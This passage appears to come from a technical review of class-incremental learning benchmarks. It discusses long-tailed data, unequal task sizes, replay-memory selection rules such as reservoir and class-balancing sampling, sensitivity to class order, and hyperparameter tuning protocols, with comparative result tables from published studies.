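Sakai and Hotta's scores also do not show one order to be consistently harder. With 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, their method reached 26.8% in the ordered version and 36.2% in the shuffled one. But on ImageNet-Subset, it scored higher in the ordered version, with 41.7% against 36.1%. They say that the ordered version generally gives higher accuracy because shuffling causes more forgetting, but this cannot explain the CIFAR-100 result.

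Pre-trained models have made a much larger difference. Dai and colleagues used features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and reached an average accuracy of 89.63% on long-tailed CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 0.01. Their reference model, trained on the original balanced data, scored 90.62%. So with good features and a method built for rare classes, losing most of the images lowered accuracy by only about one point. The drop was larger in some other domains, such as 8.6 points on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds.

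However, strong features do not protect every method. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers built on the same frozen models. It uses a simpler kind of imbalance, in which 30% of the classes keep all their images and the other 70% have five each. The table gives last-task accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with features from DINOv2 and from an older model, MoCo-v3.

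| Method | DINOv2 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| AnaCP with the new correction | 82.65 | 68.57 |
| SimpleCIL | 80.42 | 55.32 |
| AnaCP | 72.90 | 57.38 |
| AIR | 64.87 | 65.13 |
| RanPAC | 49.30 | 31.23 |
| GACL | 48.78 | 30.78 |

SimpleCIL, the most basic method here, only averages the features of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The others calculate a classifier with an exact formula, and Tran and colleagues describe several of them as state of the art on balanced data. With DINOv2, SimpleCIL beat GACL and RanPAC by more than 30 points.

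GACL's accuracy fell further when the rare classes had fewer images. It scored 81.23% when they had 50 images each and 48.78% when they had five. The whole training set shrank by only 17%, from 18,500 images to 15,350, so the total number of images cannot explain the 32-point fall. GACL was still 95.38% accurate on the most common classes, but only 12.50% accurate on the least common ones. The 12.50% cannot be the average for all 70 rare classes, because the overall score would then be about 37% rather than 48.78%.

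Tran and colleagues trace the problem to the formula's inversion of a matrix of feature statistics. Five images capture very little of a class's variation, so the inversion magnifies noise in the directions that matter for that class. Their correction adds artificial examples, each made by blending the features of two real images of a rare class and rescaling the result to the usual length. A class of size $N_c$ gets $T - N_c$ such examples, where $T$ is the size of the largest class in the task, up to a limit of 200. A class with five images therefore gets 195 blends, all made from the same five originals.

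This raised GACL from 48.78% to 65.51%, still far below SimpleCIL. Only the combination with AnaCP beat SimpleCIL, by 2.2 points, and it had an advantage: Tran and colleagues tuned its settings on images they had set aside before making the data long-tailed, while the other methods ran with default settings. On CIFAR-100, the set-aside images included 100 for every class, even classes with five training images.

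The ranking of methods also depends on which pre-trained model supplies the features. AIR, which gives rare classes more weight, trailed SimpleCIL by 15.6 points with DINOv2 but led it by 9.8 points with MoCo-v3. Long-tailed results from one pre-trained model therefore don't reliably predict results from another.

Training the features further does not always help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental*, found that fine-tuning on long-tailed CIFAR-100 could lower a pre-trained model's overall accuracy because of the rare classes.

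### More classes in some tasks than in others

The effect of unequal numbers of classes per task is easier to study if nothing else changes. *Online Class-Incremental Learning For Real-World Food Image Classification* (Raghavan, He and Zhu, 2023) uses food-image streams in which the number of classes per task and the number of images per class both vary and classes recur, so the effects are hard to separate. CLARE's losses in SemiRealCL probably came from how it fills its memory.

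Han, Na and Hwang (2024) ran a cleaner test on CIFAR-100 in *Semantic Prompting with Image-Token for Continual Learning*. They kept all the images and changed only how the classes were grouped, so joint training scored 92.33% every time. Any change in a method's score must come from the grouping or from chance.

The experiments mainly concern prompt-based methods, which keep a pre-trained model frozen and train small sets of extra inputs, called prompts, that influence its output. These methods store no images. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt learn prompts for particular tasks and must select the ones that suit a test image. Han and colleagues' I-Prompt chooses prompts from the visual content of each part of the image, without first identifying the task. FOSTER, BiC and iCaRL store 20 images per class. All the methods start from the same type of pre-trained model, and the scores are last-task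 accuracy.

| Method | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 10 tasks of 10 | 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 50 classes, then 25 tasks of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | 87.22 | 87.83 | 88.56 | 87.88 |
| BiC | 77.30 | 82.72 | 80.84 | 73.96 |
| iCaRL | 69.52 | 74.60 | 73.63 | 68.87 |
| I-Prompt | 84.62 | 87.63 | 80.75 | 63.26 |
| CODA-Prompt | 80.66 | 86.19 | 78.23 | 61.23 |
| DualPrompt | 77.39 | 82.38 | 73.44 | 52.98 |
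| L2P | 77.70 | 84.41 | 69.27 | 49.80 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 63.86 | 68.01 | 69.06 | 60.21 |

The most revealing comparison is between the first and third columns, which differ only in that the third merges the first ten tasks into one. The later tasks have five classes in both. All four prompt-based methods did worse with the merged task, and L2P lost 8.4 points, even though merging should make the problem easier because the model learns half the classes together and there are 11 tasks instead of 20. The three methods with a memory improved by 1.3 to 4.1 points, and naive fine-tuning gained 5.2.

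With ten equal tasks, L2P was 16 points ahead of naive fine-tuning. With 50 classes in the first task and five in each later task, its lead was 0.2 points, and with two in each later task it was 10 points behind. In that two-class setting, FOSTER led I-Prompt by almost 25 points, but the two tied on ten equal tasks, which alone would suggest that a stored memory is unnecessary. Some of FOSTER's lead may come from having so many tiny tasks rather than from the unequal sizes, since there is no equal split with two classes per task to compare it with.

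Han and colleagues argue that the older prompt methods struggle because uneven tasks make it harder to choose the right prompts. That cannot fully explain the problem, because I-Prompt does not predict the task and still lost 3.9 points between the first and third columns. These methods also mask absent classes during training, which may contribute. In a two-class task, each class is then trained against only one other, so its scores may not be comparable with those of the 50 classes that the model learned together.

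Han and colleagues also tried milder differences in size across five tasks. The number of classes per task fell steadily from 30 to 10 in one version, rose from 10 to 30 in another, and went 10, 30, 5, 40, 15 in a third. The three older prompt methods did well with equal or shrinking tasks and worse with growing or fluctuating ones, while I-Prompt scored about the same in all of them. In another test with random task sizes, I-Prompt's lead grew as more tasks arrived.

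A large first task can matter just as much for networks trained from scratch. In Sakai and Hotta's experiments on shuffled long-tailed CIFAR-100, PODNET scored 23.9% with ten equal tasks and 35.5% in the ten-task test that began with half the classes. iCaRL barely changed, going from 21.4% to 21.0%. Gradient Reweighting, a method for imbalanced data, rose from 29.7% to 34.3%, so it went from almost six points ahead of PODNET to about one point behind. Liu and colleagues began all their main tests with 50 classes, which may also have favoured PODNET.

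### More images in some tasks than in others

Tasks can have the same number of classes and still differ greatly in how many images they contain. Hong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Anchored Prompting for Task-Imbalanced Continual Learning*, split long-tailed data into ten tasks and gave every class within a task the same number of images. The tasks arrived from largest to smallest, from smallest to largest, or in random order. These are the last-task accuracies on CIFAR-100, where DAP is their own method:

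| Method | Largest task first | Smallest task first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 61.49 | 55.47 | 56.12 |
| CODA-Prompt | 58.98 | 41.84 | 42.56 |
| DualPrompt | 51.79 | 45.72 | 48.82 |
| L2P | 50.26 | 48.73 | 49.43 |

The ranking of the three older methods reverses when the smallest task comes first instead of the largest. CODA-Prompt leads L2P by almost nine points with the largest task first and trails it by seven with the smallest first. All three task orders use long-tailed data, so a balanced benchmark could not have shown which method to choose.

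Hong and colleagues measured DualPrompt's accuracy on each new task and how much of it the model later lost, to see why task order matters so much. The model forgot little when the largest tasks came first, but it learned the small later tasks poorly. When the smallest tasks came first, it severely forgot the early ones.

A control experiment then used one image per class in every task. The model forgot less than in the version with growing tasks, though it should have forgotten at least as much if scarce data were the only cause. This suggests that large later tasks further damage what the model learned from small ones. From the fifth task onwards, accuracy on new tasks also held steady in the control, while it kept falling in the version with shrinking tasks. A run of large early tasks may therefore make it harder to learn from small ones later.

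The change in ranking may be specific to CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, CODA-Prompt outperformed DualPrompt and L2P in all three orders.

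## How much does a balanced replay memory help?

*Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Chrysakis and Moens, 2020) raised accuracy from 28.1% to 40.2% on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes by changing only which images the replay memory kept. The same change should make very little difference on the standard version, where classes are the same size. Balancing the memory can help a lot, but it isn't automatically an unfair advantage, because any method that stores labelled images can do it.

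### Rules for filling a memory

The simplest rule, the fixed class quota, gives each of the $c$ classes seen so far an equal share of the memory's $m$ places.

Reservoir sampling ignores classes and goes through the stream one image at a time:

1. It stores every image until the memory is full.
2. After that, it stores the $n$th image with probability $m/n$.
3. Each newly stored image replaces a random old one.

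This gives every image the same chance of being in the memory. Before the $n$th image arrives, each earlier image is there with probability $m/(n-1)$. The new image pushes out any particular stored image with probability $1/n$, so the earlier image's chance becomes

$$\frac{m}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{m}{n}$$

which is also the new image's chance.

Chrysakis and Moens proposed class-balancing reservoir sampling, which starts in the same way but treats a class as capped once it has had the most stored images, even in a tie. When the memory is full, what happens to a new image depends on its class:

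- If the class is not capped, the new image replaces a random image from the largest class in the memory.
- If the class is capped, the new image can only replace another image of its own class. It does so with probability $m_c/n_c$, where $m_c$ is the number of images of the class in the memory and $n_c$ is the number seen so far.

Under this rule, the memory keeps every image from a class with fewer than $m/c$ images in the whole stream, and a random sample of the images from each larger class.

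Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, allow any compromise between equal and proportional shares. If the stream has contained $n_i$ images of class $i$, the target share for that class is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0$ all classes get equal shares of the memory, and with $\rho = 1$ the shares match the stream, as in reservoir sampling. The rule then accepts and removes images to move the memory towards these targets. Kim and colleagues designed it for photographs with several labels, which are harder to balance. For example, removing a photograph to reduce the number of people might also remove one of the few toasters.

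Hemati and colleagues go further and give rare classes more space than common ones. They reason that a class that returns often needs less replay, because the stream itself refreshes it. Their frequency-aware rule sets the quota of class $c$ to

$$q_c = m\,\frac{1/o_c}{\sum_j 1/o_j}$$

where $o_c$ is the number of tasks in which the class has appeared. If a rare class has too few stored images to fill its quota, more common classes take the spare places.

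Suppose that a stream has 900 images of class A and 100 of class B, and that the memory has room for 100 images:

| Rule | Stored images of A | Stored images of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | about 90 | about 10 |
| Partitioning reservoir sampling with $\rho = 0.5$ | 75 | 25 |
| Class quota, or class-balancing reservoir sampling | 50 | 50 |
| Frequency-aware rule, with A in the first nine tasks and B in the tenth | 10 | 90 |

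The last row depends on when B appears, because the frequency-aware rule counts tasks rather than images. If B came first, the memory would hold 100 images of B after one task. When A arrived, both classes would have appeared once, so the rule would discard 50 images of B. B's quota would grow again as A kept returning, but no new images of B would arrive to fill it, so the memory would end with 50 images of each class. The rule would also give A and B equal shares if each appeared in only one task, even if A had nine times as many images.

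### Why equal classes hide the choice

When every class has the same number of images and appears in one task, reservoir sampling already gives each class a nearly equal share of the memory without using the labels. In this case, the quota, the frequency-aware rule and partitioning reservoir sampling with any value of $\rho$ are all designed to give the same shares, so a researcher who tests only on classes of equal size has little reason to look for a better rule.

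Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, created imbalance by training on one task for 3, 10 or 30 times as long as on the others. Reservoir sampling was among the best memory selection rules when all tasks had equal time, but it fell behind as the imbalance grew. Their own rule applies reservoir sampling only to images that the current memory predicts poorly but that could help a model learn. It did as well as reservoir sampling on balanced streams and better on unbalanced ones.

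Balancing could even lower accuracy slightly when classes are the same size. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues found that replacing old images early in a task lowered final accuracy, because the model replayed fewer images of old classes while it was still seeing plenty of new ones. Class-balancing reservoir sampling stores every image of a new class until that class catches up with the largest one, so it may replace old images early more often than plain reservoir sampling does.

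### What happens on unequal streams

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, split the MNIST digits into five tasks, with 2,000 images in one task and 200 in each of the others. A 300-image memory filled by reservoir sampling would hold about 214 images from the large task and 21 from each small one. Their alternative keeps images whose gradients point in different directions, so that the memory is varied. An image's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the network's weights.

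On five streams, each with a different large task, reservoir sampling averaged 69.1%, compared with 76.5% for the exact version of this method and 78.0% for a faster version. The largest gap on any stream was almost 15 points.

Aljundi and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that reservoir sampling does especially badly when small tasks come early and a lot of training follows. When the small tasks all came first and the large task came last, reservoir sampling had its best score, 76.6%, and narrowly beat the exact version. The comparison also has no class quota, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from variety or just from a more balanced memory.

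Chrysakis and Moens compared gradient-based selection with class balancing. They kept 1%, 3%, 10%, 32% or 100% of each class's images, so CIFAR-100 classes had between 5 and 500 images. Classes arrived one at a time, and the memory held 1,000 images. All methods started from a pre-trained network and used weighted replay, which replays an image more often if its class has few stored images.

| Memory rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
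|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Reservoir sampling | 54.7 | 28.1 |
| Gradient-based selection | 63.3 | 23.0 |
| Class-balancing reservoir sampling | 73.4 | 40.2 |

Gradient-based selection, which chooses varied images, did better than reservoir sampling on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, so it is not a reliable substitute for balancing classes. It was also about ten times slower than the other selection rules on these datasets.

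The CIFAR-100 stream has about 14,600 images, and reservoir sampling keeps roughly 7% of them, so a class with only five images has a 70% chance of having none stored. Across all class sizes, about 21 of the 100 classes would have no stored images, and the network would almost certainly forget them. Class balancing would keep all five images of each of the smallest classes and about 11 images of each of the other classes.

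Weighted replay cannot fix this problem, because it needs something to replay. Chrysakis and Moens tested it separately on uneven CIFAR-10 streams:

| Memory rule | 1,000 places, uniform replay | 1,000 places, weighted replay | 5,000 places, uniform replay | 5,000 places, weighted replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 54.2 | 56.7 | 68.7 | 73.1 |
| Class-balancing reservoir sampling | 74.4 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 |

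With 1,000 places, weighted replay recovered only 2.5 of the 20 points that separated the two rules under uniform replay. With 5,000 places, it recovered 4.4 of 8 points, probably because the reservoir then held about 17 images of each of the smallest classes instead of three or four. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a larger memory also reduced class balancing's lead over reservoir sampling, from 12.8 points with 100 places to 1.9 with 5,000.

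Kim and colleagues tested whether helping the small classes hurts the large ones. They used COCOseq, a stream of about 35,000 photographs with 70 kinds of object in four tasks. With a memory of 2,000 photographs, they measured mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not.

| Classes | Training photographs per class | Reservoir sampling | Partitioning reservoir sampling |
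|---|---|---|---|
| Common | more than 900 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Medium | 200 to 900 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Rare | fewer than 200 | 26.9 | 39.7 |
| All | – | 50.2 | 55.3 |

With a balanced memory, rare classes gained almost 13 points, while common ones lost less than half a point. The gains were larger on long-tailed streams with one label per image. There, replacing reservoir sampling with a balanced memory raised accuracy from 52.6% to 68.5% on MNIST and from 55.1% to 69.9% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Joint training with a single pass through the SVHN data reached 70.7%, so nearly all of reservoir sampling's gap to joint training on that stream came from how it filled the memory.

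### Rare classes that return

In Hemati and colleagues' unbalanced streams, common classes appear in every task and rare classes have a 10% chance of appearing in any given task. The next table gives final CIFAR-100 accuracy over all classes and missing-class accuracy, which covers only the classes absent from the last task. The three replay versions differ only in how they fill the memory.

| Method | 10% of classes rare: all classes | 10% rare: missing classes | 50% of classes rare: all classes | 50% rare: missing classes |
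|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 58.0 | 5.0 | 40.8 | 8.0 |
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 57.7 | 11.4 | 45.6 | 20.5 |
| Replay, class quota | 59.5 | 30.9 | 52.0 | 35.7 |
| Replay, frequency-aware rule | 60.8 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 40.9 |

When 10% of classes were rare, the four methods differed by only about three points in overall accuracy but by 47 points in missing-class accuracy. About nine of the ten rare classes would be absent from a typical last task, so even a 47-point improvement on them would add only about four points to overall accuracy. The frequency-aware version gained less than that overall, which implies it did about 1.6 points worse than naive fine-tuning on the other classes.

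The memory rules store very different numbers of images from these classes. With Hemati and colleagues' default memory of 2,000 images, reservoir sampling would store about two images of each rare class and a quota would store 20. The frequency-aware rule would aim for about 105, leaving 10 or 11 for each common class. When half of all classes are rare, more of them have to share the memory, so the target falls to about 36 each. This could explain why the frequency-aware rule's lead over the quota in missing-class accuracy shrank from 21 points to 5.

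On TinyImageNet, helping the rare classes lowered overall accuracy more clearly. When 10% of classes were rare, the replay method ER-ACE with a frequency-aware memory had the best missing-class accuracy, 37.6%, but its overall accuracy was only 24.3%. Naive fine-tuning scored 33.5% overall and 2.0% on missing classes. Most of the overall loss came from ER-ACE rather than the memory rule, since ER-ACE with reservoir sampling scored 26.0% overall. Plain replay with a frequency-aware memory was a better compromise, with 33.0% overall and 22.0% on missing classes. A researcher looking only at overall accuracy would still choose naive fine-tuning, even though it had almost completely forgotten the rare classes.

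### A balanced memory does not balance training

Even when the memory stores the same number of examples for every old class, each new class has about 24 times as many training examples as each old one by the end of the standard 20-task test. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) compares the resulting bias towards recent classes to the dominance of large classes in long-tailed data.

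In *Reducing the stability gap for continual learning at the edge with class balancing*, Wei, Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues (2025) tested how much this imbalance between new and old classes matters. They used CORe50, a set of images of 50 household objects, in a stream of 391 tasks. After the first task, each task has 300 images of a single object, which may be new or familiar. Their method, latent replay, stores a network's intermediate features instead of the original images to save space. By the end, a memory of 500 items holds an average of ten per object, so the images in a new task outnumber the stored items for each old object by about 30 to 1.

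The two remedies tested change the training but not the storage rule. One weights each class in inverse proportion to its number of examples in the memory and the new task combined. The other trains on only as many new images as the memory holds for its smallest class.

| Stored items | Latent replay | With class weights | With fewer new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| 1,000 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
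| 1,500 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.1 |

With 500 stored items, class weights helped as much as doubling the memory. With 1,500 items, neither remedy noticeably changed final accuracy, but both made the model more stable. Wei and colleagues recorded the lowest accuracy that each class reached after the model first learned it. With 1,500 items, class weights raised the average of these lows from 6.2% to 12.2%. Even with class weights, the model misclassified an average of about 88% of a class's items at that class's lowest point.

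Balancing by class also ignores differences within a class. *D-CBRS* (2022) points out that class-balancing reservoir sampling implicitly treats all images of a class as equally informative. If 90% of the dog photographs in a stream show one breed, a memory could hold the right number of dog photographs but very few of other breeds.

*Non-Uniform Memory Sampling in Experience Replay* (Krutsylo, 2025) tested whether replaying some stored images more often than others improves performance. The experiments used reservoir sampling on an equal split of CIFAR-10. Each of 50 trials kept the same images in memory but gave them different random weights, which determined how often the model replayed them. With 500 stored images, the best weighting scored 45.9%, compared with 41.3% for uniform replay. The best weighting beat uniform replay by 2.3 points with 200 images and by 3.7 with 1,000.

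These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because Krutsylo compared the best of 50 weightings, chosen after seeing the results, with a single uniform trial for each random seed. The uniform scores with 500 images had a standard deviation of 1.85 points across seeds. If repeated trials varied that much by chance, the best of 50 would typically be about four points above the average, even if the weights had no effect. Some of that variation comes from differences between seeds, which the comparison held fixed, so chance may not explain the whole gain. A fairer test would have used the best of 50 uniform trials. It's still plausible that some images are more useful to replay, but random weights don't provide a way to find them in advance.

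### When is a balanced memory unfair?

Class balancing needs only each image's label and a count for each class. Both are available when a method selects images to store, because class-incremental learning trains on labelled images. Class-balancing reservoir sampling doesn't need task boundaries or advance knowledge of the stream, and in Chrysakis and Moens' experiments its records took up at most 0.13% as much space as the stored images. A balanced memory is therefore a legitimate choice for any replay method, even on a very uneven stream.

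A balanced memory becomes an unfair aid if its balancing rule uses information that a real system would not have. ExStream, one of the methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison, uses the number of classes in the stream to divide its memory before training. A system that meets new classes unexpectedly could not do this. Labels may also arrive late or not at all, in which case reservoir sampling still works but class balancing does not.

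Comparisons are also unfair if only some of the methods have a balanced memory. On Chrysakis and Moens' uneven CIFAR-10 streams, changing the memory rule made a difference of almost 19 points. The best and worst of the four replay methods that Wang and colleagues compared on the balanced dataset were only about three points apart. If one method used a quota and another used reservoir sampling on an uneven stream, the effect of the memory rule could easily hide the difference between the methods.

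The standard benchmark helps balanced memories in one way that a real stream may not, because its classes have more than enough images to fill a quota of 20. In Chrysakis and Moens' version of CIFAR-100, the smallest classes have too few images to fill that quota, and no storage rule can make up for the missing ones.

Using equal shares also means treating all classes as equally important, which fits the balanced test sets most benchmarks use. Kim and colleagues kept $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0.2 for their balanced test, which made the shares nearly equal. For a test set in which common objects appeared more often, they set $\rho$ to 0.5 to give those objects more of the memory. The right balance depends on which mistakes matter in use, and a system that mostly sees common objects may have good reason to store more of them.

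## How far does a score depend on the class order and on tuning to a known split?

The same method can get very different scores even when the class split stays equal and the memory stays balanced. In one experiment with six CIFAR-100 classes, EWC's last-task accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 39% depending on the class order. In another, the EASE method scored 15 points lower on the same test images when researchers tuned its settings on bird photographs instead of on images like those in the test.

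### Running every order

A benchmark with $N$ classes in $K$ tasks of $M$ classes each has $N!/(M!)^K$ possible class orders, because the order within a task doesn't matter. For 100 classes in ten tasks that is about $10^{92}$, so nobody can try them all. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, therefore used only six classes in three tasks of two, which gives

$$\frac{6!}{(2!)^3} = 90$$

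They trained each method on all 90 orders and compared the full range of last-task accuracy with the range from three random orders, a typical number in published work. The next table shows their CIFAR-100 results and the estimates from EDGE, their procedure for choosing three orders. DER here is Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds a new feature network for every task and is unrelated to DER++.

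| Method | Lowest of all 90 | Lowest of three random | Lowest with EDGE | Highest of all 90 | Highest of three random | Highest with EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50 | 26.17 | 12.50 | 39.00 | 27.50 | 28.17 |
| DER | 16.83 | 24.17 | 26.35 | 45.50 | 34.17 | 41.33 |
| FOSTER | 16.00 | 20.67 | 16.67 | 38.33 | 23.50 | 30.17 |
| MEMO | 21.83 | 36.50 | 35.67 | 56.67 | 51.17 | 56.67 |
| iCaRL | 36.33 | 43.00 | 38.50 | 53.33 | 43.00 | 43.33 |
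| L2P | 71.83 | 83.83 | 72.83 | 92.50 | 87.33 | 92.00 |
| RanPAC | 98.50 | 98.67 | 98.67 | 98.83 | 98.83 | 98.83 |

Across the three random orders, EWC's lowest score is 26.17% and DER's is 24.17%. Across the full set of orders, EWC's lowest score is 12.50% and DER's is 16.83%. Someone who used only the three random orders to choose the method with the better worst case would have picked the wrong one.

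However, three random orders have only a 3 in 90 chance of including the worst one, and papers that report the mean of three runs don't usually present the lowest run as a worst case. The reversal is a good reason not to read a small range as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the reported means are wrong.

Some of the spread may also come from chance in training, since Lai and colleagues report only one accuracy per order. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) separates the effects of class order and random seed for a method that stores no images. On CIFAR-10, the version with a convolutional network had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over 15 random seeds with a fixed order, and 2.6 points over five orders with a fixed seed. On CIFAR-100 the seeds mattered more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points over seeds and 1.5 over orders. A very low score for one order could therefore be partly due to an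 unlucky training run.

### How EDGE chooses its orders

EDGE looks for extreme orders without training anything. It uses only the names of the classes:

1. It turns each class name into a list of numbers with CLIP's text encoder, and calculates how similar each pair of classes is.
2. For a hard order, it puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, so that the tasks differ from each other. It starts with the task that is least like the rest and keeps adding the least similar task that remains.
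3. For an easy order, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and keeps adding the most similar task that remains.
4. It draws a third order at random.

EDGE tries several groupings of the classes and compares them by the similarity between neighbouring tasks:

$$S = \frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\;\sum_{c \in C_i}\;\sum_{c' \in C_{i+1}} \text{Sim}(c,c')$$

The hard order is the one with the lowest $S$, and the easy order is the one with the highest. For 100 classes in ten tasks, the search takes about half a second.

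The reasoning is that a network has to change more when the next task is very different, so it forgets more. Across the 90 orders, accuracy did rise with $S$ for most methods. EDGE found EWC's worst order exactly and came within about a point of the worst case for FOSTER and L2P. But it missed MEMO's worst case by 14 points and DER's by 9.5, compared with 7.3 for random sampling on DER.

EDGE did better at estimating the whole distribution of scores. Lai and colleagues measured how far the estimated scores would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. EDGE's estimate was at least as close as random sampling's in 22 of 23 combinations of method and dataset. In the 90-order experiment, random sampling needed five or six orders to match what EDGE achieved with three.

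EDGE saves much more work when there are many possible orders. On CUB-200, L2P scored 58.5% on the hard order and 72.3% on the easy one. Only six of 600 random orders gave a lower score than the hard order, and none gave a higher score than the easy one. If the hard order is among the worst 1%, a researcher would need to try about 300 random orders for a 95% chance of finding one as bad.

Class names predict image similarity less well in specialist fields. For a set of skin-lesion images, the rank correlation between name similarity and image similarity was 0.28. It rose to 0.65 after a language model expanded each name into a short visual description.

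### How many random orders are enough?

Lai and colleagues also argue that random sampling is impractical even for estimating the mean. For 100 classes, they say that an estimate within 0.1 of the true mean, at 95% confidence, takes about 20,000 orders. This is far too pessimistic. Leaving out a correction that is negligible here, their theorem asks for

$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2|\Omega|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

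orders, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible orders, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is the tolerance and $\delta = 0.05$ is the accepted chance of failure. The number of possible orders appears because the proof divides the accepted chance of failure among all of them, as if each needed its own guarantee. But there is only one mean to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives

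$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184.4$$

so 185 orders are enough, however many orders exist. Even the original formula gives only about 10,800 with the exact number of orders, because the figure of 20,000 relies on a rough approximation of $|\Omega|$.

Both formulas give a number of orders that is sufficient but not necessary, because they allow for accuracy jumping between 0% and 100% from one order to the next. Real accuracy varies much less. EWC's 90 scores span 26.5 points, so if they are roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation is about 5 points. The mean of three random orders would then typically be off by about 3 points. With the same spread in a larger benchmark, averaging around 100 orders would give a result within one point of the mean over all orders, at 95% confidence.

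The theory behind adding extreme orders has a similar problem. Lai and colleagues calculate that including one very easy and one very hard order reduces the number of random orders needed to about 50. The reduction comes from assuming that all accuracies lie within ten points of each other. Under that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality requires only two random orders and no extreme ones.

They also describe random sampling as biased, but the mean score over randomly drawn orders is unbiased because the high and low errors cancel on average. Three seeds can still give a misleading mean, and the error won't cancel across papers if they all use the same seeds.

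The complaint about the reported spread is sound. The usual formula divides the sum of squared deviations by three, but an unbiased estimate of the variance from three runs divides it by two. Dividing by three understates the variance by a third on average. Even with the right formula, three runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times it.

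EDGE, by contrast, overstates the spread, because it deliberately picks extreme orders and treats them as a sample. L2P's scores on CUB-200 across 600 random class orders spanned less than 15 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. EDGE's estimate would be at least 5.6 points because of the hard and easy orders alone. EDGE is therefore more useful for finding good and bad cases than for estimating a mean and standard deviation.

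### Does order matter as much with 100 classes?

The six-class experiment probably exaggerates the effect of class order on a normal benchmark. DER's accuracy varied by 28.7 points over the 90 orders in that experiment, but its EDGE scores on the full CIFAR-100 ranged only from 56.4% to 60.2%. The true range on CIFAR-100 is probably wider, because EDGE can miss the extremes. Still, favorable and unfavorable groupings have more chance to balance out when there are more classes and tasks.

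Large gaps between methods remained after these changes. On the full CIFAR-100, iCaRL reached 40.6% on its easy order, far below DER's 56.4% on its hard order. Small gaps are less reliable because the methods' ranges can overlap, as MEMO's range of 55.0% to 59.0% does with most of DER's.

On CUB-200, RanPAC scored slightly higher than MOS, another method that uses a pre-trained model, over three random class orders (89.5% versus 89.1%). With EDGE, MOS ranged from 87.7% to 90.2% and RanPAC from 89.3% to 89.9%. RanPAC's narrower range makes it the safer choice, although MOS had the highest single score. RanPAC's score also barely varied in the six-class experiment, which is related to how it uses its pre-trained features.

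### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

The other hidden advantage is tuning on the full sequence of tasks. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Sungmin Cha and Kyunghyun Cho point out that many papers even tuned their methods directly on the test images. Their alternative has two phases, and Cha and Cho later named it the Generalizable Two-phase Evaluation Protocol:

1. Split a tuning dataset into the same number of tasks, with the same number of classes per task, as the eventual test.
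2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, and train the method with each one on five class orders.
3. Keep the combination with the best balance of last-task accuracy and average accuracy.
4. Train the method with those settings on five class orders of a different dataset, and report the result.

They applied this to nine methods that learn from scratch and six that use pre-trained models, in more than 8,000 runs. One test used two separate sets of 100 ImageNet classes, each divided into ten equal tasks. The table shows last-task accuracy, first with each method's original settings and then with the tuned ones.

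| Method | Original settings, tuning classes | Tuned settings, tuning classes | Tuned settings, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 61.96 | 63.31 | 70.23 |
| FOSTER | 60.68 | 58.36 | 61.46 |
| MEMO | 59.59 | 57.91 | 61.94 |
| Weight Alignment | 53.34 | 54.67 | 59.89 |
| PODNET | 46.66 | 55.35 | 57.48 |
| BiC | 39.61 | 54.22 | 58.77 |
| Plain replay | 41.21 | 44.78 | 44.27 |
| iCaRL | 40.50 | 42.58 | 42.44 |

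Six of the eight methods scored higher on the new classes, and the other two fell by half a point or less, so these results don't show that tuning inflated absolute scores. The new classes may be easier, and only joint training on both sets could show whether they are, so the useful evidence is in the gaps between methods.

DER kept its lead on the new classes, beating FOSTER and MEMO by more than eight points, although the original papers on those two methods and a third, BEEF, had reported small improvements over DER. DER was already ahead on the tuning classes, so the move to new data widened an existing lead. It had the highest last-task accuracy in nine of the ten tests of methods trained from scratch and narrowly lost the other to FOSTER. Its drawback is that the model grows with every task.

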